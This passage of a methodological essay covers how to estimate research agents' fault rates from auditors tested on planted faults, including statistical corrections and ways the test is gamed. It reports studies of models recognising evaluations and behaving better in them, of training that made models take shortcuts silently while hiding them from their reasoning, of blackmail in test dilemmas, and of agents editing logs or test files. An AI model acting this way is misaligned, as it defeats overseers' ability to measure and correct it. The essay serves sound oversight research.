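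*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of errors in scientific papers written by people. The papers' authors acknowledged each error or a retraction notice confirmed it, so the labels don't depend on what a model can find. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used the 26 SPOT papers in mathematics and computer science that have errors in equations or proofs, with 29 errors in total. It reports that one call to a language model per paper would have caught more than half of the errors. An experimenter could correct each paper, plant a different error of the same kind and rerun the test. The result would be weak evidence about research agents, however, because people made the original errors, and none of them are leaks, misused metrics or omitted runs.

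Collections of natural faults are all biased because they contain only the faults that somebody found. Suppose agents have committed 100 faults, 50 easy and 50 hard, and that any auditor catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. If one auditor's findings make up the collection, it will contain 45 easy faults and 5 hard ones. A similar auditor tested on that collection will catch about 41 of the 50, or 82%, although it would catch only 50% of all the faults. Planted faults don't have this bias, because the experimenter knows about every one. An auditor might therefore get the same score on planted faults and on a collection of natural ones, yet miss far more of the natural faults that exist than either score suggests.

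Unlabelled faults also distort the count of false alarms, as they did in Zhou's controls. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* warns that a paper in SPOT may contain smaller errors besides the one its authors acknowledged.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given the same auditors planted and natural research faults matched in type, size and evidence. Luo and colleagues came fairly close by using one auditor throughout. But their planted faults were leakage and metric misuse, while the agents' own faults were forms of cherry-picking, so their results cannot separate the effect of planting from the effect of fault type.

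A better design would start from projects in which an agent has committed a known fault.

1. The experimenter collects natural faults by a method that doesn't rely on any of the auditors in the test. A program can compare training and test rows, and a job list that the agent cannot edit will show which runs the paper left out.
2. The experimenter repairs the fault and runs the project again. This gives a version without that fault, though any other faults remain.
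3. The experimenter plants a fault of the same type in the repaired version, using a standard operator. It should move the result by about the same amount as the natural fault and leave evidence in the same kinds of file.
4. Every auditor gets the same instructions and judges the natural, planted and repaired versions separately. Model auditors read each version several times in fresh sessions. A human auditor sees only one version of each project.
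5. The experimenter counts a catch only if the auditor names the fault, and counts the same complaint about the repaired version as a false alarm.

Many of the natural faults could come from planted opportunities. In the hospital task by Bao and colleagues, for example, the agents chose the leaking columns themselves, and the experimenters knew in advance which columns leaked. This avoids the bias towards faults somebody happened to find. But it produces only faults the experimenter thought to make possible, so the study should also include natural faults from ordinary projects.

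Keeping all three versions within one project matters because of Xue's finding about multiple defects. If the planted fault were in a clean project and the natural one in a project with other defects, an auditor might miss the natural fault only because it had stopped at one of the others. In this design, both faults sit among the same other defects. A further set, with the planted fault in an otherwise clean project, would show how much those defects affect detection.

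The study should test, separately for each type of fault, whether auditors catch the same share of planted and natural faults. This matters for estimating how often agents misbehave from a planted-fault score. It should also test whether auditors that do better on planted faults do better on natural ones, which is enough for choosing between auditors. If every auditor caught natural leaks at half the rate of planted ones, the shares would differ but the auditors would rank in the same order.

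Comparing the shares of planted and natural faults caught requires a moderately large study. Suppose one auditor reads each version once and catches exactly one of the two faults, planted or natural, in 40% of the projects. With *n* projects, the standard error of the difference between the two shares is about √(0.4/n). With 160 projects, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. Leakage, metric misuse and cherry-picking would each need about 160 projects for the same precision.

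Testing whether auditors rank similarly on planted and natural faults takes more auditors than most studies have used. With 12 auditors and a correlation of 0.5 between the planted and natural scores, the 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.83, so the result would be compatible with no relationship. Using one model with several prompts would add less information than using the same number of different models, because the model would probably miss similar faults each time. The analysis would also have to compare auditors with similar false-alarm rates, for the same reason that software researchers compare test suites of equal size.

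Even a clear result would apply only to the agents that produced the natural faults. An experimenter would have to repeat at least part of the study with new agents, especially if developers had used the auditor's verdicts to improve those agents.

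## From a detection score to an estimate of how often agents misbehave

The auditor that Luo and colleagues tested caught 83% of planted leaks when it had the paper, logs and code. That figure alone isn't enough to estimate how often agents leak test data, because the experimenters put those leaks there. That also requires running the same auditor on projects where nobody planted a leak, counting how many the auditor flags, and correcting the count for the leaks it misses and the sound projects it flags by mistake. The result is an estimate of the share of projects that contain a leak, intentional or not.

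### Correcting the flagged rate

Let *t* be the true rate, meaning the share of the agent's runs that contain a leak. The auditor flags leaky runs at its sensitivity *s* and sound runs at its false-alarm rate *a*, so the share of runs it flags is

f = s·t + a(1 − t)

Solving for *t* gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The sensitivity comes from planted faults, the false-alarm rate from clean controls, and the flagged rate from the agent's own runs.

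Suppose the auditor, which has a false-alarm rate of 22%, flags 30% of an agent's runs. It would flag 22% even if the agent never leaked anything, so leakage has raised the flagged rate by 8 points. Each point of true leakage raises it by 0.61 points, so the true rate is about 8 ÷ 0.61, or 13%. A flagged rate of 15% would give a negative estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to a model that compares review comments, sets negative estimates to zero. But if the flagged rate is further below the false-alarm rate than chance can explain, that false-alarm rate probably doesn't apply to those runs.

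An uncorrected flagged rate is too high when the true rate is below a ÷ (a + 1 − s), which is 56% for these figures, and too low when the true rate is above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same kind of threshold for models that grade other models' answers. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, reports that a model judge flagged cheating in 15.4% of the failed attempts analysed, and calls this a lower bound because the judge may have missed some. It is a lower bound only if the judge raised almost no false alarms. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would flag 15.4% of attempts if the true rate were about 14%.

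### When the rates do not apply

The estimate of 13% assumes that the auditor catches the agent's own leaks as often as planted ones, which nobody has shown for research faults. If it catches only 50% of the agent's own leaks, the denominator shrinks from 61 percentage points to 28, and the same flagged rate of 30% implies a true rate of about 29%.

When given only the paper, the auditor flagged 47% of the leaky projects and 56% of the sound ones. With those rates, the correction would turn a flagged rate of 30% into an estimated true rate of (30 − 56) ÷ (47 − 56), or 289%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assumes for this reason that sensitivity exceeds the false-alarm rate. The formula also works for a test that is reliably worse than chance, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. But the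 95% interval for the gap between the auditor's two rates runs from about −23 to +5 points, so the auditor may have been guessing, and its flags carry no usable information about the true rate.

An auditor that flags nothing is just as useless. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. When the sensitivity and false-alarm rate are both zero, the correction becomes zero divided by zero.

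The model judge in that system wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate ignored its notes and scores. The gate failed a conversation only for a crash, a missing reply or a broken hard-coded rule. An experimenter who measured the sensitivity of the notes and applied it to the gate's flags would get a confident estimate of zero. Both rates have to be measured on the output that produced the flags.

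The most direct way to measure an auditor's sensitivity to natural faults is to have people check records it passed as well as ones it flagged. Reviewers did this for *ReproBridge* (2026), where agents tried to reproduce published results. They checked 818 outcomes and judged 779 valid. Each of two model auditors had wrongly flagged only four of the valid outcomes, or 0.5%. However, the reviewers found only 39 invalid outcomes. At that rate, collecting 100 natural faults would take about 2,100 checks, which is a good reason to plant faults instead.

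### How much to trust one flag

Suppose an agent leaks test data in 5% of its runs. Among 1,000 runs, the auditor with logs and code would produce roughly these results:

| | Runs with a leak | Sound runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 42 | 209 | 251 |
| Passed | 8 | 741 | 749 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 42 of the 251 flagged runs, about 17%, contain a leak. Epidemiologists call this share the positive predictive value:

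predictive value = s·t ÷ (s·t + a(1 − t))

When 5% of runs are leaky, the share of the auditor's flags that are correct is low because sound runs outnumber leaky ones by 19 to 1, so even a moderate false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones. In the balanced test by Luo and colleagues, where half the projects were faulty, 79% of the same auditor's flags were correct. For half its flags to be correct at the 5% rate, the auditor would need a false-alarm rate of about 4.4%.

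A laboratory could still use this auditor to estimate the leak rate over many runs, since the correction doesn't require knowing which flags are right. But the laboratory shouldn't reject a paper because of one flag. A pass is more informative, because only about 1% of runs that pass contain a leak.

### Sampling error

Luo and colleagues measured sensitivity and the false-alarm rate for leakage on 100 projects each. The 95% interval runs from about 75% to 89% for sensitivity and from about 15% to 31% for the false-alarm rate. The second interval includes 30%, so if an auditor flags 30% of an agent's runs, all of those flags may be false alarms.

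The standard error of the corrected rate combines the uncertainty in all three measured rates. With *n* runs from the agent, *c* clean controls and *m* faulty records, it is

√[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)²·a(1 − a)/c + t²·s(1 − s)/m ] ÷ (s − a)

If the auditor flagged 60 of 200 runs, the standard error of the 13% estimate is about 8 points, compared with 3 points for the flagged rate. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from below zero to 29%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* warns that this simple interval performs poorly. Lee and colleagues improve it by adding a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which here gives 0% to 28%. The estimate is therefore compatible with an agent that never leaks and with one that leaks in more than a quarter of its runs.

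Auditing more of the agent's runs, even an unlimited number, would narrow the simple interval only to about 1% to 25%, because the auditor's own error rates are uncertain. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. When faults are rare, most runs are sound, so a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects far more runs than an equal error in the estimated sensitivity.

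An experimenter limited to 200 test records should therefore split them unevenly. Lee and colleagues propose testing about ten records of each kind first, then dividing the rest to make the interval as short as possible. For these leakage figures, the best division is about 176 clean controls and 24 faulty records, which cuts the margin from 12 points to 9 if the number of audited runs is unlimited. But 24 faulty records are too few to measure sensitivity well, which matters if the experimenter also wants to compare auditors. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 600 clean controls and 100 faulty records.

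Edwards and colleagues give a medical example with the same weakness. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, and the correction reduced this to 2.4%. The corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the study that checked the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV.

All these intervals treat runs as independent. If an agent attempts 20 projects ten times each, one badly arranged data folder might cause a leak in all ten runs of its project, and the true uncertainty will be larger than the intervals show. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* deals with a similar problem by resampling whole papers instead of single comparisons. An experimenter could likewise resample whole projects instead of single runs.

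### The older seeding estimator

If people confirm every fault before counting it, there are no false alarms, and the correction reduces to the flagged rate divided by the sensitivity. This is the estimator that Harlan Mills proposed for seeded bugs, usually written with counts:

natural faults in total = natural faults found × planted faults ÷ planted faults found

Suppose an experimenter plants 20 faults in a large project, and an auditor finds 15 of them along with 6 natural ones. The estimated total number of natural faults is 6 × 20 ÷ 15 = 8, which leaves 2 undiscovered.

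The calculation assumes that the auditor finds natural faults as often as planted ones, 75% of the time. If it finds natural faults only half as often, or 37.5% of the time, the six it found imply a total of 16, with ten undiscovered. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, acknowledges that the assumption of equal difficulty may not hold in practice.

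That report also covers a version without planting, in which one tester's findings serve as the tags for a second tester. In one example, two testers find 25 bugs each, four of them the same, so the estimate is 25 × 25 ÷ 4, or about 156 bugs in total, with a 90% interval of 88 to 328. The estimate is too high if the testers use different methods, because their findings overlap less, and too low if some bugs are hard for everyone, because both testers find the same easy ones.

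A failure of this kind may leave no trace in the result. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) estimated the number of missing actions from the overlap between incomplete logs. In a live test with real log failures, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. In simulations where logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that the remaining record could not show, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time and was barely wider than before.

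The seeding method can also give a confidence level when an audit finds no natural faults. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) covers the case where testers have found all *S* planted faults and at most *k* natural ones. It gives the confidence that the program contains no more than *k* natural faults as S ÷ (S + k + 1). With 20 planted faults and *k* = 0, this is 20/21, or 95%. If the program did contain one natural fault, and it was as easy to find as the planted ones, testers would find all 20 planted faults before it only one time in 21. If natural faults are harder to find than planted ones, the 95% is too high.

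### Weighting by fault type

Overall sensitivity depends on the mix of planted faults, as it did for the Rigor Auditor, and false-alarm rates can also differ between fault types. Until we know how common each fault is in agents' work, it is safer to correct the estimate for each type separately, using that type's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The corrected estimates shouldn't be added up, because one run can contain several faults.

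Anyone who needs a single sensitivity for all types of fault has to estimate each type's share of natural faults. Counting only the faults that auditors find would give too much weight to the types that are easy to detect. Litvak suggests dividing each type's count by the auditors' sensitivity to that type, so if they catch 10% of a type, each fault they find counts as ten. Suppose an auditor finds 40 natural leaks and 10 cases of unreported runs, and its sensitivity is 80% for leaks and 20% for unreported runs. The corrected counts are 50 and 50, so the overall sensitivity is 50%. Weighting by the uncorrected counts would give 68%.

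Litvak notes that this fails for a type that no system can catch, which may be true of some deletions, because there could be any number of them even when none are found. The 1977 report has the same gap in its estimates by difficulty. In one example, the second tester finds no hard bugs, so their number can't be estimated unless someone already knows what share of all bugs is hard.

The false-alarm rate also needs care because researchers define it differently. The correction needs the share of clean *records* that the auditor flags. Zubeldia and colleagues instead report the share of *flags* on clean papers that a panel judged clearly false, so their percentages can't go into the correction. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5 raised fewer false flags on the machine-learning papers, 9 instead of 12, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the reported rate rose from 9% to 13%. The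 breakdown by type of flag is still useful, because the panel rejected 67% of the strongest systems' flags about mathematics in the machine-learning papers but only 3% of their flags about general issues across both fields.

### Repeated readings

If a model auditor's verdicts on the same record vary, having it read each record several times can help, but the effect depends on how the experimenter combines the verdicts. The table shows how the leakage figures would change if every reading were independent.

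| Rule | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Gap | Share of flags that are right at a 5% true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 83% | 22% | 61 points | 17% |
| At least one of three readings flags it | 99.5% | 53% | 47 points | 9% |
| At least two of three | 92% | 12% | 80 points | 28% |
| All three | 57% | 1% | 56 points | 74% |

Counting a record as faulty if any one of the three votes flags it catches almost every leak but makes the auditor worse at telling leaky runs from sound ones. A majority vote separates the two most widely, so it suits estimating how often leaks occur. Requiring all three votes to flag a record suits an editor who wants to act on individual cases.

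Repeated readings of the same record may not be independent. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times and found that the repeats caught no additional errors. The experimenter therefore has to measure the complete rule's detection rate on planted faults and its false-alarm rate on clean controls, instead of calculating them from single readings. The number of different records limits the precision of these estimates, so reading 100 controls three times doesn't give the precision of 300 controls.

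The auditor has to work under the same conditions in the test and the audit. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) tested whether earlier rounds of checking and repair affect how readily a model reports an error. It used 465 correct mathematical solutions, where any flag is a false alarm. It also used incorrect solutions from the same sources, to tell whether fewer false alarms came from better judgement or just more reluctance to flag. The models became more reluctant to flag errors after the earlier rounds. An auditor tested in fresh sessions may therefore have different error rates when it works through an agent's projects in one long session.

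Agreement between two auditors is no substitute for measured rates. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In 93.6% of runs, its two model judges agreed about whether the agent had cheated. People also labelled some of the harder runs. The judges agreed on 23 of these, but their verdict matched the human label in only 18 of the 23.

### Comparing two agents

An auditor may detect one agent's faults more easily than another's. Suppose agent A leaks through a single obvious line of code, and the auditor catches 83% of its leaks. Agent B spreads its data handling over many files, and the auditor catches 50%. The false-alarm rate is 22% for both.

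| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True leak rate | 20% | 30% |
| Flagged rate | 34.2% | 30.4% |
| Estimate using A's sensitivity for both | 20% | 14% |
| Estimate using each agent's own sensitivity | 20% | 30% |

Using the same sensitivity for both agents makes B look better, even though B leaks more often. More runs would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. Two language models answered biology questions, and a third judged the answers. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. With separate error rates for each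 model, the interval no longer excluded the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

Another method that Fiedler tested, PPI++, got the direction right but overestimated Gemma's lead. It starts from a sample of the agent's own runs that people have labelled:

estimate = fault rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flagged rate in all runs − flagged rate in the labelled sample)

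When the auditor is poor, λ is small and the estimate relies mainly on the human labels. For example, suppose people find leaks in 15% of the labelled runs, and the auditor flags 33% of those runs but 30% of all runs. If λ is 0.33, the estimate is 14%. Planted faults can't replace the labelled sample, because the method requires data on how often the agent's own runs are faulty. This method is probably the better choice when experts can label a few hundred runs, while planted faults are more practical when natural ones are rare.

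To compare two agents using planted faults, the experimenter should apply the same operators to both agents' projects and use clean controls from each. Fiedler recommends reporting how much the gap between sensitivity and the false-alarm rate differs between the models. With 100 faulty and 100 clean records per agent, the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points, so the experimenter could easily miss a moderate difference in visibility. Even a small difference in visibility matters when the agents are nearly equal. On mathematics questions, where the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, the shared correction produced a clear but false lead for Qwen.

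### The minimum report

Readers can check an estimate only if they can see every number behind it. A report should at least name the operators and give the number of valid mutants, the number of clean controls, both error rates for each fault type with their intervals, and the evidence the auditor received. Readers need the number of valid mutants because invalid ones lower the measured sensitivity. If 14% of the planted leaks were invalid, as *Tampered ML* estimates for its own flaws, and the auditor flagged those no more often than sound projects, its sensitivity to valid leaks would be 93% instead of 83%. The estimated leak rate would then fall from 13% to 11%.

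An entry for one agent and one fault type could look like this, with invented counts built around the published leakage rates:

```
fault type:         leakage
operators:          add test rows to the training set;
                    duplicate rows before a random split
valid mutants:      100 of 116 planted, judged by two reviewers
clean controls:     100, from the same agent
evidence supplied:  paper, logs and code; prompt named the fault
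readings:           one per record, in a fresh session
sensitivity:        83%   (95% interval 75-89%)
false-alarm rate:   22%   (15-31%)
agent's own runs:   60 of 200 flagged
estimated rate:     13%   (0-28%)
if the auditor catches
50% of natural leaks: 29% (0-59%)
```

The last entry is included because the interval above it covers only sampling error, not the possibility that natural leaks are harder to catch than planted ones. Until someone measures that difference, a report should show how much the estimate depends on it.

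## How the test can be gamed and what limits that

A corrected leak rate is reliable only to the extent that everyone behaves in the test as they would outside it. An agent may recognise a planted opportunity and leave it alone. A developer may train the agent on the published operators, and an experimenter can raise the mutation score by discarding mutants that would lower it. Even without dishonesty, the score loses some of its meaning when a developer does the job properly and fixes whatever the test reveals.

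### When an agent recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut at rate *h* when it thinks the work is real and at rate *g* when it thinks it is being tested. It recognises a share *r* of test runs as tests, and mistakes a share *r′* of real projects for tests. Then

rate in the test = r·g + (1 − r)h

rate in real work = r′·g + (1 − r′)h

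and the test understates the real rate by (r − r′)(h − g). The error disappears if the agent cannot tell the two apart, or if recognising a test makes no difference to what it does.

Current models can tell tests from real use fairly well. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 sessions from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models read each session and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The session's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test session scored higher than a randomly chosen real one between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

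Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, because an agent busy with a project may never wonder whether it is being tested. Counting how often an agent mentions being tested unprompted is no more reliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and version 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the share of sessions in which the model mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An experimenter who relied on these mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

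Suppose two agents recognise tests at those rates during the work itself, never mistake a real project for a test, and never take a shortcut in a test they recognise. Otherwise, both take shortcuts 20% of the time. Their measured shortcut rates would be 17.5% and 10.9%, although they behave identically in real work.

It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of Olmo 3* summarises work by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK institute, which found that models seem safer in tests when they say they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another group that found little effect. Both results concern awareness that the model states. Evidence about unstated awareness comes from changing a model's internal activity. *Eval Awareness is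 Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic weakened the features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that respond to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Li and colleagues point out that recognition could also have the opposite effect, with a model behaving badly in a simulation because it expects no consequences there.

An outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument*.

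Rewording the prompts may not do much to stop models from recognising a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found that the signs of awareness survived rewriting. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. For a research agent, a project somebody might really want done would therefore matter more than an invented laboratory with convincing email addresses. Classifying rows of coloured shapes under a secret rule is probably not such a project.

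An experimenter can also measure how recognisable a particular test is by mixing its sessions with the same agent's ordinary projects and asking the model to sort them. This takes little extra work if the ordinary projects already exist. A score near 50% is reassuring if the model answers honestly, but Li and colleagues did not test whether it does. A score near 90% removes the main reason for assuming that the agent behaved as it does in ordinary projects, though it doesn't prove that the agent behaved differently.

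The most direct countermeasure is to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2026) trained a model to add type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. Adjusting the model's internal activations then made it write code in tests as it did in deployment. The researchers derived the adjustment from the model as it was before this training, so the method did not depend on knowing the habit in advance. It does require access to the model's internals, which outside auditors of commercial agents rarely have, and the adjustment may change more than the model's awareness of tests.

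### Training on the operators

A developer who trains an agent on published operators can improve its score without improving its research. The best evidence comes from a different kind of test, which uses fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of runs. The researchers then trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined that option in newly generated dilemmas of the same kind, and the rate fell to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these cut it to about 1%.

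Training a model on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce its misbehaviour on a separate set of automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without removing much of it. They got the same improvement on the test from a data set one twenty-eighth the size, in which the model only advised users about their own dilemmas. The model trained on this smaller set did best on the audits. Two models could therefore score nearly the same on the dilemmas and still differ in the wider behaviour the dilemmas were supposed to represent.

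The training dilemmas were new rather than copied from the test, which matters for planted faults. If a developer has trained an agent to notice test rows in a training file, planting 200 different rows in another project will not show whether the agent learned to notice only that kind of fault. The experimenter has to hold back whole operators (types of planted fault) from training. For example, an agent trained on copied rows might be tested on a split that puts the same patient's scans in both the training and test sets, or on a feature that gives away the answer.

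Comparing an agent's scores on published and sealed operators shows how much of its improvement is limited to faults made with the published ones. If an agent reports 90 of 100 faults made with published operators and 70 of 100 made with sealed ones, the gap is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 11. Some of that gap may be because the sealed faults are harder, so the experimenter also needs both scores from before the training, or from an agent that never had it.

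Sealing an operator prevents outsiders from checking whether it produces valid faults, and the operator loses its value once developers learn what it is. An experimenter can address both problems by rotating operators and publishing each one with all its mutants when it is retired. But scores from successive years then come from different tests, so a few operators have to stay the same throughout to make the scores comparable. Secrecy is also incomplete for agents that run on a company's servers, because every test record passes through those servers.

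Even a description of a test may affect how a model behaves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites evidence that knowledge about evaluations learned in training may make models behave more safely during evaluations without mentioning that they are being tested.

### Penalties that teach silence

Penalising an agent for visible faults can reduce their visibility more than their number. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes this effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model, where the penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from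 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise in signs reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts taken silently | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

Someone who read all the reasoning would have counted about a tenth fewer shortcuts and thought the training was working slightly, while a search for suspicious words would have made it look like a great success. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning them.

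This kind of pressure also occurs outside small experiments. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward signal for Claude Mythos and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Other training pressures can also keep shortcuts out of the written reasoning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, when training included a term that discouraged open models from drifting far from their original behaviour, they learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described honest attempts at the problem.

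A planted-fault test can become unreliable when the auditor's verdicts feed back into training. If a developer penalises an agent whenever the auditor finds logged runs that the paper leaves out, and the auditor's flags then fall by half, the agent may be reporting more of its runs or logging fewer. Comparing the logs with a job list kept by the computing system can show which. It also helps to use separate auditors for training and measurement, and to keep the second auditor's verdicts out of training. The developer then gives up some useful feedback and has to tolerate reasoning that looks bad in the logs.

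### Auditors that flag too much

One auditor described earlier reported defects in 98 of 100 clean cases. Clean controls expose this, but the scoring rule has to make it unprofitable. Suppose an auditor gains one point for flagging a mutant and loses *k* points for flagging a clean control, and a share *m* of the records are mutants. Flagging everything earns, per record,

m − k(1 − m)

which is zero when k = m ÷ (1 − m). If half the records are mutants, a penalty of one point is enough to cancel the gain. If 80% are mutants, as may happen when an experimenter economises on controls, the penalty has to be four points.

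Heavy penalties for false alarms can cost an auditor points for reporting a real fault, because a control can contain natural faults, as many of Zhou's did. Somebody therefore has to read each objection to a control before counting it as a false alarm, and if the auditor raises many objections, this may take more work than any other part of the test. A heavy penalty may also lead an auditor to stop giving verdicts, so testers need to count abstentions separately.

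### Auditors that recognise the editing

An auditor can also score well by learning what edited records look like. The climate-policy study removed the phrases that revealed its planted flaws, but a model's general style is harder to remove. Li and colleagues found this when they had six models each judge sessions from all six. Every judge rated the sessions from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Differences between the models that produced the sessions explained 11.25% of the variation in the scores, when they should have explained none. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages with another model barely changed the effect.

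Lightly rewriting only the mutants therefore probably won't hide who edited them. The remedy closest to what Li and colleagues recommend is to take the mutants and the controls from the same source, in this case by having the same model make a harmless edit of similar length to every control. This roughly doubles the editing work, and an edit meant to be harmless sometimes introduces a real fault.

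### Choices that raise the score

The experimenter's choice of operators can change a score more than any difference between auditors. Waks and Glocker would have reported very different results for the same 18 model judges if they had chosen different faults.

| Operators included | Judgments | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 144 | 104 | 72% |
| The six that leave a contradiction | 108 | 101 | 94% |
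| The two that leave something out | 36 | 3 | 8% |

An experimenter who planted no omissions would report a score of 94% in good faith. Publishing the list of operators before the audit, with a fixed number of mutants for each, prevents the experimenter from choosing a favourable set afterwards. The published list could still be too easy, so someone other than the auditor's developer should write it.

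The other easy way to raise a score is to discard survivors. If an auditor catches 70 of 100 mutants and the experimenter then declares 15 of the 30 survivors equivalent, the score rises from 70% to 82% (70 ÷ 85). Some of the 15 may really be equivalent, but such judgments can be badly wrong, since the tests caught half of the mutants on Bhadra's list of supposedly equivalent ones.

The person who judges equivalence should therefore not know which mutants survived. Mixing caught and surviving mutants takes more reviewing time, but it prevents the reviewer from favouring the audit result. The report can also give the score both ways, as 70% with every mutant counted and 82% after the exclusions, so that readers who distrust the exclusions can see how much they change the score.

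### One model in every role

Using one model to write the research code, plant the faults and run the audit can make a weak auditor look strong. Barnes considers mutation tests especially important when a single agent writes the code, writes the tests and then evaluates them, and thinks it promising to have an agent produce the mutants too. That greatly reduces the work, but a model is unlikely to plant a kind of fault that it doesn't recognise as a fault, so its audit is unlikely to be tested on the faults it would miss.

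Suppose 30% of the faults in an agent's projects are of kinds the model does not recognise, and it catches 90% of the rest. If the model plants the test faults itself, it plants only kinds it recognises, so it scores 90%. Its real sensitivity is 0.7 × 90%, or 63%. Planting more faults would narrow the confidence interval around 90% without bringing the estimate closer to 63%.

A second model helps only if it has different blind spots, and faults with a known answer key make this measurable. Suppose auditor A misses 20% of the planted faults and auditor B misses 30%. If their misses were unrelated, they would both miss 6% of them. If both miss 15%, they share many of their blind spots, and agreement between them is weak evidence that a project is sound. (Part of the overlap may come from faults that are hard for anybody, including people.)

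This comparison still misses the kinds of fault that nobody planted. A different model, or preferably a person from the field, can write some of the mutants to widen the range, though the second option takes expert time. Natural faults that people have found in agents' projects are another source of faults to plant. The only countermeasure for kinds nobody has thought of yet is to keep looking.

### Logs that the agent cannot edit

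Several of these countermeasures depend on records that the agent cannot change. Waks and Glocker say that an agent could game their check if it could edit the approved plan, the answer key, the observations or the list of permissions. A matching digest doesn't show that a file was accurate when it was stored, so the system that runs the jobs, not the agent, should write the log.

Barnes proposes a "supervision log" that records every change to every file, with the time, regardless of who or what made it. An auditor could use it to see that a test file changed just before the final score improved. Such a log requires storage and some care with private data, and on a long project it may be too large to read without a program. It can also have gaps, as Atinafu and Cohen's record of opened files may have had. The experimenter should test the log before relying on it, for example by making 50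 known changes and counting how many appear.

### Blind injections at LIGO

The surest way to stop people or agents from recognising a test is to hide it in ordinary work. Physicists have done this on a large scale at LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, which measures tiny changes in the distance between mirrors several kilometres apart. In the years before LIGO's first detection, a small team had permission to move the mirrors secretly so that the detectors would record what looked like a passing wave. The other scientists knew this might happen, but not whether or when it had.

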